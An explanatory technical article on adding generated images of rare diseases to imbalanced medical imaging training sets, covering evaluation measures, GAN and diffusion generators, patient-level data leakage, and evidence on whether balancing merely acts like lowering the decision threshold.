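# Adding generated images of rare diseases to imbalanced medical imaging data: effects on recall and precision, and when the gains hold

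## Why rare diseases are missed, and how a classifier is scored

A medical image classifier estimates whether an X-ray, scan or photograph shows a particular disease. Developers build one by training a neural network, essentially a large formula with adjustable weights, on images that doctors have labelled. These collections usually contain far more healthy images than diseased ones, and a classifier trained on them tends to miss the disease. One remedy is to train a second model to generate artificial images of the rare disease, then add those images to the training set. Whether this helps depends on what was wrong with the original classifier and on which performance measure is used.

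Medical imaging datasets often contain few examples of a disease, and classifiers often miss it. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) covers 166 pairings of a dataset with a diagnostic task, and in 32 of them fewer than 1% of the examinations showed the finding. A breast cancer screening contest run by the Radiological Society of North America drew 1,537 working algorithms. On 10,830 single-breast examinations from outside the training data, the median algorithm correctly cleared 98.7% of the cancer-free breasts but found only 27.6% of the cancers. One would expect rarity to produce few false alarms and many missed cancers, but it may not be the whole explanation, since contest entries vary in quality and small cancers are hard to see.

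### From an image to a decision

A digital image is a grid of numbers, with one or more for each pixel. The network passes the grid through many layers of arithmetic, which condense it into a list of numbers called features that vary with the edges, textures and shapes in the picture. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the logit. A fixed function called the sigmoid then converts the logit to a score between 0 and 1. For example, a logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of −3.9 gives 0.02.

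To turn a classifier's score into a decision, someone must set a threshold, the score above which an image is labelled diseased. The usual default is 0.5. In *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) give the example of a score of 0.6, which is positive at a threshold of 0.5 but negative at 0.7.

Training sets the network's weights. The network scores a small batch of labelled images, and a loss function measures how far the scores are from the labels (1 for diseased, 0 for healthy). Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With cross-entropy, the most common loss, each image pushes its own logit up or down by the difference between its label and its score.

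### Why few diseased cases push the scores down

Suppose a training set has 10,000 images, of which 9,800 are healthy and 200 show the disease. The diseased images are the minority class, at 2%. If the untrained network gives every image a score near 0.5, each healthy image pushes the scores down with a strength of about 0.5 and each diseased image pushes them up equally hard, so the total downward push is 49 times as strong. If the network could not tell the images apart, the loss would be lowest with a score of 0.02 for every image. Training also proceeds in batches, and with 32 images per batch, slightly more than half of the batches contain no diseased image and therefore give no upward push.

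To some extent low scores are correct. A score that estimates a probability has to reflect prevalence, the share of patients in a given population who have the disease. Imagine an appearance that is ten times as common among sick patients as among healthy ones. Where half of all patients are sick, a patient with that appearance has a 91% chance of having the disease. Where 2% are sick the chance is 17%, by Bayes' rule:

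0.02 × 10 / (0.98 + 0.02 × 10) = 0.17

For the probability of disease to reach 0.5, the appearance would have to be 49 times as common among sick patients as among healthy ones. Changing the prevalence shifts all of these probabilities but leaves patients in the same order (Ma, Lyu and Zhang, 2026, *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?*). This order is the classifier's ranking, and it does not depend on the threshold.

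A classifier can rank patients usefully and still never report the disease at the default threshold. In *MIRROR*, Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026) trained a network on 7,200 chest X-rays to recognise 14 findings and tested it on 12,000 others. At the default threshold of 0.5, it produced no positive results for 11 of the 14. Cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, was among the 11, although a random patient with an enlarged heart scored higher than a random patient without one 83% of the time. This is an extreme case, since the network was trained for only four passes over the data and the images were 64 by 64 pixels.

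Having only 200 cases causes a different problem from their 2% share. In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tracked networks during training on 30 imbalanced datasets, all tables of measurements rather than images. Within three passes over the data, the networks classified at least 99% of the majority cases correctly, while in most datasets the share of minority cases they got right fell to zero. The networks later fit the minority cases, often perfectly, but did much worse on unseen cases, which suggests they had memorised the few examples available. According to *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025), researchers have known since the 1990s that networks fit the majority first.

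The ratio between the classes did not determine the outcome alone. In Mustapha and colleagues' experiments, a dataset with 110 majority cases for each minority case caused no difficulty because the two classes looked very different. The early collapse did not occur on a mammography dataset at 42 to 1, but it did on a bacterial dataset at 36 to 1, probably because that dataset contained only seven minority cases.

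*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) examines why memorising should hurt the rare class more. It treats the last layer of a network as a linear classifier, which separates classes with a flat boundary through the space of features. With thousands of features and not many more images, some boundary will usually separate the training classes perfectly, partly by exploiting accidental details. Every training case then lies on the correct side, at least a certain distance (the margin) from the boundary. The scores of new cases instead follow a bell curve, part of which falls on the wrong side. In a simulation of 10,000 cases with 4,000 features and a 15% minority, more than half of the minority training scores sat exactly at the edge of the margin, and accuracy suffered far more on new minority cases than on new majority cases. Lyu and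 colleagues found the same shape of scores when they retrained only the last layer of an image network on 555 everyday photographs, a tenth of them in the minority class.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier trained on the 9,800 healthy and 200 diseased images is tested on 10,000 new patients, of whom 200 are again sick. At a certain threshold, it flags 100 of the sick patients and 98 of the healthy ones. Its *recall*, the share of diseased patients it flags, is 50%. Clinicians call this sensitivity. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of healthy patients it flags, is 1%, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it does not flag, is 99%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is 100 out of 198, or 51%. Its *accuracy*, the share of all patients it classifies correctly, is 98%, but a program that called everybody healthy would also be 98%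 accurate.

Lowering the threshold finds more of the sick patients. If recall rises to 80% and the false-positive rate to 6%, the classifier flags 160 sick patients and 588 healthy ones, and precision drops to 21%. Precision drops because the increase of five percentage points in the false-positive rate applies to 9,800 healthy people.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of recall and specificity. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals 2 × true alarms / (2 × true alarms + false alarms + missed patients).

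| | Everybody called healthy | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged (of 200) | 0 | 100 | 160 |
| Healthy patients flagged (of 9,800) | 0 | 98 | 588 |
| Recall | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 1% | 6% |
| Precision | undefined | 51% | 21% |
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 74.5% | 87% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Balanced accuracy is better at the lower threshold and F1 at the higher one, but neither accounts for the relative harm of a missed patient and a false alarm. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* and found that only F1 fails both of their tests. A model with the correct probabilities does not necessarily get the best F1, and F1 reflects neither purely statistical quality nor the harm from errors.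 They would derive the threshold from the medical decision instead. For example, surgeons who operate extensively on ovarian tumours with at least a 10% probability of cancer accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one.

In the table, lowering the threshold finds 60 more sick patients but adds 490 false alarms, about eight for each additional patient found. A clinic willing to accept nine per additional patient would choose the lower threshold, even though F1 falls from 0.50 to 0.34. If each false alarm leads to a risky biopsy, a clinic might well keep the higher threshold.

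Precision also depends on prevalence, so a classifier with the same recall and false-positive rate has lower precision where the disease is rarer. Klontzas and colleagues describe a commercial detector of lung clots with 94% recall and 95% specificity. At a hospital where 3% of patients have a clot, its accuracy is 95%, but 63% of its alarms are false.

### Measures that need no threshold

Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, *AUROC*, is the probability that a random diseased patient scores higher than a random healthy one. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Joining the two thresholds in the table to the ends of the curve with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.88. The 200 sick and 9,800 healthy patients form 1.96 million pairs, so the sick patient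 scores higher in about 1.7 million of them.

*AUPRC* is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A random ranking gets an AUPRC equal to the prevalence (0.02 in the example), not 0.5, so an AUPRC means little without knowing how common the disease was in the test set. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy's network had an AUPRC of only 0.184 for an enlarged heart, but 2.7% of the test patients had one, so that is 6.8 times what chance would give.

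Researchers disagree about whether AUROC or AUPRC is better suited to rare diseases. Klontzas and colleagues recommend AUPRC because, they argue, the many healthy patients can make AUROC misleadingly high. Van Calster and colleagues do not consider AUROC misleading, and object that AUPRC mixes prevalence into what should be a measure of ranking. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked out the mathematical difference in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. For each diseased patient, both measures count the healthy patients who score higher. AUROC weights all these false positives equally, while AUPRC divides by the share of all patients who score that high, so an error near the top of the ranking counts more than one near the bottom.

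Their result weakens the usual argument for AUPRC, because the choice of measure depends on which errors matter, not on how rare the disease is. AUPRC rises little when a sick patient with a very low score, whom nobody would look at again, moves up the list. Its extra weight on the highest scores makes sense if a hospital can follow up only those few patients. For comparing two ways of training a classifier on the same test patients, AUROC is the simpler measure of ranking.

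### The ordinary remedies

*Oversampling* means showing the classifier the real minority images more often. In the example, each diseased image would appear 49 times as often as each healthy one. The two classes then influence the scores equally, but the network still has only 200 diseased images to learn from, and Zhou, Gao and Huang (2026) warn in *Strategies for Class-Imbalanced Learning in Multi-Sensor Medical Imaging* that copying encourages memorisation. When Mustapha and colleagues tried oversampling, recall rose somewhat, mostly through worse performance on the majority class.

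*Reweighting* gives errors on the minority class more weight in the training loss. A common formula divides the total number of images by the number of classes times the number of images in the class. *ReclAIm* (2025) uses it in a system for monitoring and retraining medical classifiers. A diseased image gets a weight of 10,000 / (2 × 200) = 25 and a healthy one a weight of 0.51. The ratio is again 49, so on average reweighting affects the loss in the same way as oversampling. Both remedies raise the scores as if half of all patients were sick, which harms *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed disease rates.

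*Moving the threshold* requires no retraining, but it cannot change how the network ranks cases. In one test of a medical language model that also reads images, *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) reports that lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.072 raised recall from 70% to 85% and cut specificity from 90% to 79%. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) says to choose the threshold on training or validation data, because tuning it on the test patients makes the results look better than they are.

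*A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared these remedies on bone X-rays with five normal images to each abnormal one, tuning the threshold separately for each method. With a standard network, F1 was 0.750 without any remedy, 0.755 with oversampling and 0.741 with reweighting, differences no larger than the variation between repeated runs. AUPRC fell slightly with both remedies. But the training set held 3,948 abnormal images, nearly twenty times as many as in the example, so the comparison is weak evidence about diseases that are scarce in absolute numbers.

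Conventional data augmentation makes altered copies of real images, for example by flipping them or changing their colours. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Models for Medical Image Creation and Translation*, list changes of brightness and contrast, rotation, scaling and deformation. Training on these copies teaches the network to ignore such changes, which helps only when they do not affect the diagnosis. A left-right flip puts the heart on the wrong side of a chest X-ray, and Zhou and colleagues note that excessive scaling can blur a lesion.

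*SMOTE*, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, makes new minority examples by picking a random point on the line between a minority case and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class. This is often reasonable for a table of measurements, since a patient halfway between two sick patients in age and blood pressure may well exist. With raw images, it lays one photograph over another, so a blend of two retinas shows both sets of blood vessels, each fainter than in the original. *DR-LiteNet* (2026), on grading diabetic eye disease, mentions the risk of textures that no real eye would have, and cites work in which interpolating between the network's features gave better results than interpolating between pixels. Chen and colleagues left SMOTE out of their X-ray comparison for a similar reason. Making a new image that still looks like a patient's takes a model trained for the purpose.

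## How images of a rare disease are generated and added

A generator is a model that produces new images resembling those in its training set. To use one for a rare disease, developers divide the patients into a training group and a test group. They train a generator on the training group's images, or adapt an existing generator to them, and use it to produce images labelled with the disease. They may discard the lowest-quality images. Then they train a classifier on the real and generated images and test it on real images from the test group.

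### Keeping the test patients out

The data have to be split by patient into training and test sets before any images are generated, because images of the same person share features unrelated to the disease. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026) used 10,661 photographs of single blood cells from 73 people, some of whom had leukaemia. Splitting the cells at random, which could put one person's cells in both sets, raised AUROC by about 0.04 compared with keeping each person's cells together.

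A generator can also leak test data. If its training set includes test patients, it can add near-copies of their images to the classifier's training set, even when the originals are kept out. Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, reviewed 160 studies of generated medical images and had concerns about how well some of them separated training and test data.

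Even careful studies do not always rule out overlap between the images used to train the generator and those used for testing, or between the patients in them. Jiang, Subedar and Tickoo (2026), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Long-Tail Medical Image Classification*, retrained their generator of skin lesions for each of five rounds of testing, using only that round's training images. But they describe dividing the images by disease and do not mention dividing them by patient. Sagers, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting medical image classifiers with synthetic data from latent diffusion models*, kept every photograph used to adapt their generator out of the test sets. However, they started from Stable Diffusion, a public generator already trained on a very large collection of pictures, and could not confirm that this collection contained none of their test photographs.

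Images made by altering real scans should go in the same split as their originals, as they do in *The K-Space Signature*, a 2026 paper on detecting faked MRI scans. Generated images can also affect the choice of settings. *Medical Image Classification on Imbalanced Data Using ProGAN and SMA-Optimized ResNet* (2025), on chest X-rays from the COVID-19 pandemic, tested on real images only but put generated ones in both the training and validation sets. Settings chosen on that validation set may suit generated images better than real ones.

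### GANs, the earlier method

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives real and generated images and outputs, for each, the probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase the following quantity and the generator to decrease it:

average of log D(real image) + average of log(1 − D(generated image))

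D stands for the discriminator's output. If the discriminator gives real images 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, the sum is −0.33. If the generator improves until its images get 0.6, the sum falls to −1.02, and the discriminator's next updates raise it again. With a perfect generator, the discriminator's best output would be 0.5 for every image.

Frid-Adar, Diamant and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration of augmenting medical data with generated images in *GAN-based Synthetic Medical Image Augmentation for increased CNN Performance*. They used CT scans of 182 liver lesions: 53 cysts, 64 metastases (cancers that had spread from elsewhere) and 65 haemangiomas (benign tumours of blood vessels). They trained a separate GAN for each type, using rotated, shifted and rescaled copies of the scans because there were too few originals. Each GAN turned 100 random numbers into a 64 × 64 pixel image.

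A classifier trained with ordinary augmentation identified 78.6% of the lesions correctly. Adding 3,000 generated images to each training set raised this to 85.7%, a gain of 13 lesions, and the number of metastases it recognised rose from 44 to 52. Frid-Adar and colleagues chose the number of generated images that gave the highest accuracy on the same lesions used for the reported results, which probably makes the result look somewhat better than it is. The three lesion types were nearly equally common, so the experiment tests generated images on a small dataset rather than an imbalanced one.

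GANs are difficult to train. Their two networks may fail to converge, and in *mode collapse* the generator keeps producing the same few convincing images, which is a serious problem when the images are meant to add variety. GANs remain common, though. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues reviewed 160 studies published from 2020 to 2025 and found that 119 used GANs and 28 used diffusion models. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) still uses a GAN, adding up to 1,727 generated faces to 1,289 real ones to recognise rare disorders.

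### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the version on which much later work builds. It begins with a fixed procedure that destroys a real image in 1,000 steps. Each step shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds a little random noise, drawn separately for each pixel from a bell curve. The variance of the added noise, β, grows from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. One formula jumps straight to any step t:

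xₜ = √sₜ × x₀ + √(1 − sₜ) × ε

Here x₀ is the original image, ε is pure noise and xₜ is the noisy image. The number sₜ is the product of (1 − β) over every step up to t, and it falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. At step 250 the noisy image is 0.72 times the original plus 0.69 times the noise. At step 500 the factors are 0.28 and 0.96, and by step 1,000 almost nothing of the original remains.

Training teaches a network to undo this. A program picks a real image, a random step and some random noise, mixes them with the formula, and gives the network the noisy image and the step number. The network outputs an estimate of the noise, ε̂, and the loss is the average squared difference:

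loss = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

An estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the original image. If a pixel with the value 0.6 receives noise of 0.5 at step 250, its noisy value is 0.72 × 0.6 + 0.69 × 0.5, or 0.78. A network that estimates the noise correctly recovers 0.6, while one that estimates 0.4 gets 0.70. A single pixel's value isn't enough to separate the noise from the image, so the network can only do well by using patterns across the image. For example, a bright curve where a rib should be is probably not noise, though a lone bright pixel probably is.

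Ho and colleagues derived this loss from a probability model, then dropped the weights in the derived formula. This change puts more emphasis on heavily noised images, where the task is harder, and made the generated images much more realistic.

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise at step 1,000 and works backwards:

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ / √(1 − sₜ) × ε̂) / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ × z

At each step, the diffusion model subtracts a small part of the estimated noise (less than 1% at step 250), rescales the result, and adds a little fresh noise z, whose size σₜ is fixed in advance. Different random numbers produce different images. Newer methods take larger steps and need far fewer, often 20 to 50.

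Processing every pixel of a large image takes a lot of computation, so *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced a version that compresses the image with a separate, pretrained network, adds and removes noise in the compressed form, and then expands the result. Stable Diffusion works this way. One drawback for medicine is that the compression may remove very small lesions.

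Compared with GANs, diffusion models train more stably but need much more computing, according to Pang and colleagues.

### Asking for the disease

So far nothing determines what the image will show. *Conditioning* gives the network a description as an extra input during training, without changing the loss. The description can be a class label, which the network converts into a list of numbers. It can also be text, whose words a language network converts into lists of numbers. Each part of the image then takes in a weighted mixture of these lists (cross-attention). Jiang and colleagues chose labels because they considered general text models unsuited to the specialised vocabulary of skin disease.

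The same imbalance can affect the generator as well as the classifier, since most of its training images are healthy too. To correct for this, Jiang and colleagues oversampled the rarer classes to the size of the largest. Another option is to train a separate generator for each class, but the rare-disease generator then has to learn the anatomy from the diseased images alone.

A conditioned network may still follow its label only loosely. *Guidance* strengthens the effect. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, describe two forms. In classifier guidance, a separate classifier assesses the noisy image at each step, and the program shifts the image in the direction that raises the probability of the wanted class. Classifier-free guidance needs no second network. During training, the program deletes the label at random, typically for 10 to 20% of the images, so that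 one network learns to estimate noise both with and without a label. During generation it combines the two estimates:

guided estimate = (1 + w) × estimate with label − w × estimate without label

The guidance strength w sets how far the guided estimate goes beyond the ordinary conditioned estimate. If the estimates for a pixel are 0.50 with the label and 0.40 without it, the guided estimate is 0.60 at w = 1 and 0.80 at w = 3. Some software uses a scale on which 1 means no guidance, as *Can Diffusion Model Conditionally Generate Astrophysical Images?* (2023) explains, so a stated strength of 2 may mean w = 1.

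Guidance makes images more typical and less varied. In idealised form, it multiplies the frequency of each image by the probability that the image belongs to its class, raised to the power w, the guidance strength. If that probability is 0.9 for a textbook case and 0.3 for a subtle one, the subtle case becomes three times rarer relative to the textbook case at w = 1, and 27 times rarer at w = 3. In Ho and Salimans's tests on everyday photographs, the generated collection matched the real one best at w = 0.1 or 0.3, depending on image size, and far worse at w = 4, although individual images kept getting easier to recognise.

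They warned that losing variety could do harm where part of the data is underrepresented. Rare diseases are underrepresented, and strong guidance probably removes their early or faint cases first, which a classifier is also likely to miss.

### Working from a few dozen images

A diffusion model trained from scratch on 200 images would reproduce those images if it minimised its loss perfectly. *An Optimization Framework for Denoising Generation* (2026) measured near-copying with 100 small photographs of cats as training data. It counted a generated image as a near-copy if its distance to the closest training image was less than two thirds of its distance to the next closest. Of 1,000 generated cats, 47.1% were near-copies. A classifier trained with the generated cats still beat one trained on repeated copies of the real cats by 4.4 percentage points of balanced accuracy.

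Most recent work therefore adapts a generator already trained on millions of ordinary pictures. Adjusting all of its weights takes a lot of computation and makes it easier for the generator to memorise its training images. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced a method for language models that takes less computation and also works for image generators. It freezes the original weights and adds a correction to each large grid of weights, equal to the product of two thin grids, B × A. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid has 16.8 million weights, while two thin grids of width 8 have only 65,536 between them. The width, called the rank, limits how much the correction can change.

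*DreamBooth* (2022) sets out which images and captions to use to teach a generator one particular subject, such as somebody's dog, from three to five photographs. The caption combines a rare made-up word with the name of the general class, such as "a [V] dog", so that the new word comes to mean this dog. The generator may then start drawing every dog like the new one. DreamBooth counters this with a second loss term that trains the generator on pictures of ordinary dogs at the same time. *The Big Data Myth* (2023) describes the equivalent problem with people, where the model learns one person and forgets what people in general look like.

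In *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks*, Dushenev, Karpov and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods for a rare finding on chest X-rays. They adapted FLUX.2-dev, a general text-to-image model, with LoRA at rank 64, using about 50 X-rays and 200 training steps. All the X-rays had the same caption, "a photo of" followed by the name of the class. They then generated about 1,000 images in 20 to 24 denoising steps each, at a guidance scale of 1.5 to 2.5, and filtered none of them. The variety came only from the random starting noise. A disease varies more than a single subject such as a dog, and 50 X-rays under one caption give the generator little information about that variation. Dushenev and colleagues also do not explain how they used one adapted generator with five-fold cross-validation, so it is unclear whether the generator was trained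 on some of the test images.

*Inpainting* replaces only part of a real image. The developer marks a region, and the generator fills it in to match both the surroundings and a requested label. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (Mangussi, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies and lists making extra training data among the main uses of inpainting. For a rare disease, developers can add a lesion to one of the many healthy images. In the example of 9,800 healthy and 200 diseased images, the backgrounds could then come from thousands of patients, although the generator would still learn what lesions look like from only 200 images. Inpainting suits a local finding such as a nodule, but not an enlarged heart, which changes the outline of the whole chest. If the filled region has a visible seam, a classifier could learn to detect the seam instead of the disease.

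Researchers often repaint images that already show the disease. Jiang and colleagues used a network to outline the lesion in a skin photograph, removed the lesion, and had the generator draw a new one of the same class on the remaining skin. Their rarest class, a benign growth called dermatofibroma, had 239 photographs, about 191 of them in each training set, while the largest class had about 10,300. If the backgrounds for a class come only from its own photographs, as their description suggests, matching the largest class would require using each of the 191 about 53 times, before any generated images are filtered out.

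Images made by repainting a real photograph can stay close to the original. Sagers and colleagues repainted the central square of a photograph and then the border, so that no original pixel remained. Measured by the distance between image features, two random real photographs were 0.242 apart on average, but a repainted photograph was only 0.084 from its original.

### How many images to add

Let a be the target minority share, the fraction of the final training set that should carry the disease label. The diseased images, real and generated, then have to number a/(1 − a) for each healthy image. Subtracting the real ones gives the number to generate:

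n_new = a/(1 − a) × n_healthy − n_diseased

A dataset with 9,800 healthy and 200 diseased images needs 9,800 − 200 = 9,600 generated images of the disease to reach full balance (a = 0.5). Raising the diseased share to 20% means having one diseased image for every four healthy ones, which needs 0.25 × 9,800 − 200 = 2,250 generated images.

| Target share of diseased images | Images to generate | Generated per real diseased image | Real images among the diseased |
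|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 889 | 4.4 | 18% |
| 20% | 2,250 | 11.3 | 8% |
| 30% | 4,000 | 20 | 5% |
| 50% | 9,600 | 48 | 2% |

Some papers instead set a target ratio of minority to majority images, which equals a/(1 − a). *Generative Diffusion Augmentation with Quantum-Enhanced Discrimination for Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) works through an example with 280 majority images, 102 minority images and a target ratio of 0.7. Reaching that ratio takes 0.7 × 280 − 102 = 94 new images, which raises the minority share a to 41%.

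Others report only the synthetic-to-real ratio, the number of generated images per real one, which does not show how balanced the training set became. In the example, one generated image per real diseased image would raise the diseased share from 2% to only 3.9%. Sagers and colleagues started with 25 real images of one skin disease and 200 of each of the others, so seven generated images per real one were enough to reach parity. The best ratio has to be found by experiment because the formula does not give it. Filtering increases the number of images that must be generated. If a filter rejects half of them, full balance in the example requires generating 19,200 images.

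### Three ways of using them

The simplest method is *mixing*, in which the generated images are combined with the real ones in a single training set and the classifier trains on everything at once. When enough images are added to balance the classes fully, only one diseased image in 50 comes from a patient, so the generator's errors about the disease influence the classifier far more than the 200 real cases do.

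In *pretraining*, the classifier first trains on the generated images, alone or with real healthy images, and then continues on real images only, a stage called fine-tuning. The generated images influence the features the network starts with, and the real images then adjust how it uses them, so fine-tuning can correct some of the generator's mistakes. But it also brings back the original imbalance, so the scores for diseased patients will tend to fall again unless developers oversample, reweight or move the threshold at that stage.

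*Generating during training* means producing new images after each pass over the data instead of using a fixed set. Li, Lin and colleagues presented this method in *Iterative Online Image Synthesis via Diffusion Model for Imbalanced Classification* at MICCAI 2024, a conference on medical image computing. After each pass, their program measures the classifier's accuracy on each class of training images and assigns more generated images to the classes with low accuracy. A diffusion model trained without labels then produces these images, guided by the partly trained classifier. The next pass uses them together with the real images.

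The allotment formula gives each class a share of the generated images in proportion to e^(1 − accuracy), so a class that the classifier always gets wrong receives only about 2.7 times as many as one it always gets right. Accuracy is measured on the training images, so once the network has memorised them all, every class receives the same number. The guidance is also open to doubt, because Ho and Salimans point out that a guiding classifier must be trained on noisy images, and Li and colleagues describe no such training for theirs.

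Li and colleagues tested the method on 10,015 photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, the largest about 59 times the size of the smallest. Balanced accuracy was 76.8% with ordinary training and 80.0% with a fixed stock of diffusion images made beforehand. Generating new images at every pass, in equal numbers per class, gave 80.2%, and adding the accuracy-based allotment gave 81.5%. A fixed stock from a GAN reached 80.1%. About two thirds of the gain came from adding generated images at all, and the remaining differences are small for a comparison without error ranges. On 3,662 retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, balanced accuracy was 67.9% with ordinary training, 70.9% with the fixed diffusion stock and 72.3% with the full method. The full method requires running the diffusion model again after every training pass, and the study used 200 passes.

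## Changing the balance or improving the ranking

Adding enough generated images to balance the classes usually raises recall at the default threshold of 0.5. Lowering the original classifier's threshold also raises recall and needs no generator. For an ideal classifier, the two methods have the same effect. Real classifiers differ from the ideal in several ways, and only some of these differences give generated images an advantage.

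### Why balancing might only move the threshold

The *likelihood ratio* of an image is how often it appears among sick patients divided by how often it appears among healthy ones. The argument's first premise is that an ideal classifier ranks patients by this ratio. Suppose chest X-rays came in only three kinds. A dense shadow appears in 30% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones, a faint shadow in 30% and 10%, and clear lungs in 40% and 89%. The likelihood ratios are 30, 3 and 0.45. A clinic that can tolerate false alarms for 1% of healthy people should flag the dense shadows, which finds 30% of the sick. Flagging a tenth of the faint shadows instead would cause as many false alarms but find only 3% of the sick.

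By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the patients with the highest likelihood ratios gives the highest recall at any given false-positive rate. Ma and colleagues prove that ranking patients by likelihood ratio also gives the best possible AUROC and AUPRC, as well as the best possible balanced accuracy and F1 when each is measured at its best threshold.

The second premise is that adding images that follow the same distribution as real images of the disease changes only the *effective minority share* a, the share of diseased images in the training set. In the running example, 9,600 generated images raise a from 2% to 50%.

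Next comes the effect of a on the scores. Cross-entropy is lowest when an image's score equals the fraction of training images with that appearance that carry the disease label. To write this down, it helps to rescale the likelihood ratio L to t = L / (1 + L), which lies between 0 and 1 and equals the probability of disease when half of all patients are sick. The ideal score is then

g_a(t) = a × t / ((1 − a) × (1 − t) + a × t)

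The numerator stands for the diseased training images with this appearance, and the denominator adds the healthy ones.

The last premise is that g_a is strictly increasing for every value of a. A patient with a higher t therefore gets a higher score, so balancing doesn't change the ranking. For every threshold on the balanced classifier, some threshold on the original one flags exactly the same patients.

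| Likelihood ratio | t | Score at a = 2% | Score at a = 20% | Score at a = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.155 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 49 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.995 |

A patient with a likelihood ratio of 9 scores 0.155 when 2% of the training images are diseased and 0.9 when half are, so only the balanced classifier detects this patient at the default threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, the balanced classifier flags every patient with a likelihood ratio above 1. These are the patients who scored above 0.02 on the original classifier, so lowering its threshold to 0.02 gives the same recall and precision as adding 9,600 generated images. Adding 2,250 images, which raises the diseased share to 20%, is equivalent to lowering the threshold to 0.075. Full balancing adds the same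 constant, 3.9, to every patient's logit.

A rise in recall is therefore weak evidence of a better classifier. In the earlier example with 10,000 test patients, lowering the threshold raised both recall and balanced accuracy without changing the ranking. A study that compares classifiers trained with and without generated images, both at a threshold of 0.5, could report the same two gains even if the images did not improve the ranking.

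### Threshold tuning as a rival explanation

If the argument holds in practice, tuning the threshold should do as well as adding minority cases. Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, compared the two on 45 two-class problems. Thirty are artificial, ten use pictures of handwritten digits, and the rest use tables of measurements on breast tumours and wines. None involves medical images. For each classifier, Musayev tried 99 thresholds on held-out training data, kept the one with the highest F1, and measured F1 on separate test data. The table gives the average F1 gain over the same type of model with no SMOTE and a threshold of 0.5.

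| Model | Threshold tuning alone | SMOTE and threshold tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid) | +0.044 | +0.005 |
| Random forest (a vote among many decision trees) | +0.101 | +0.092 |
| Gradient boosting (trees added one after another) | +0.057 | +0.036 |
| Small neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 |
| Average | +0.059 | +0.076 |

On average, SMOTE seems to add a little to the gain from tuning, but only because of the neural network. The other three models did better with tuning alone, and for logistic regression, adding SMOTE cancelled nearly all of the gain from tuning.

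Tuning the threshold helps less when the minority class is very rare. In Musayev's experiments, it raised F1 by 0.120 when there were 15 to 40 majority cases per minority case, but by only 0.045 when there were more than 100. Musayev attributes this to the validation data having too few minority cases to settle on a good threshold. With 200 diseased images, setting aside a fifth for validation leaves 40 to tune on. If the true recall at some threshold is 50%, chance will typically move the recall measured on those 40 images by about eight percentage points. Those images also can't be used for training.

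*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) provides a test on chest X-rays, though with class weights instead of generated images. The researchers trained a network in two ways. The first weighted errors on a chosen finding 99 times as heavily as errors on the others. The second used no weights in training, but adjusted the scores afterwards by multiplying each probability by its weight and rescaling. With two classes, this adjustment is the same kind of transformation as g_a.

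Pneumonia made up 0.3% of the training images, and the weights gave it about as much influence as if it had made up 23%. On the weighted loss itself, weighted training averaged 0.805 over five runs and the later adjustment averaged 0.749 (lower is better). The adjustment also had a lower average loss for the other three findings tested, and its final decisions scored at least as well as those from weighted training.

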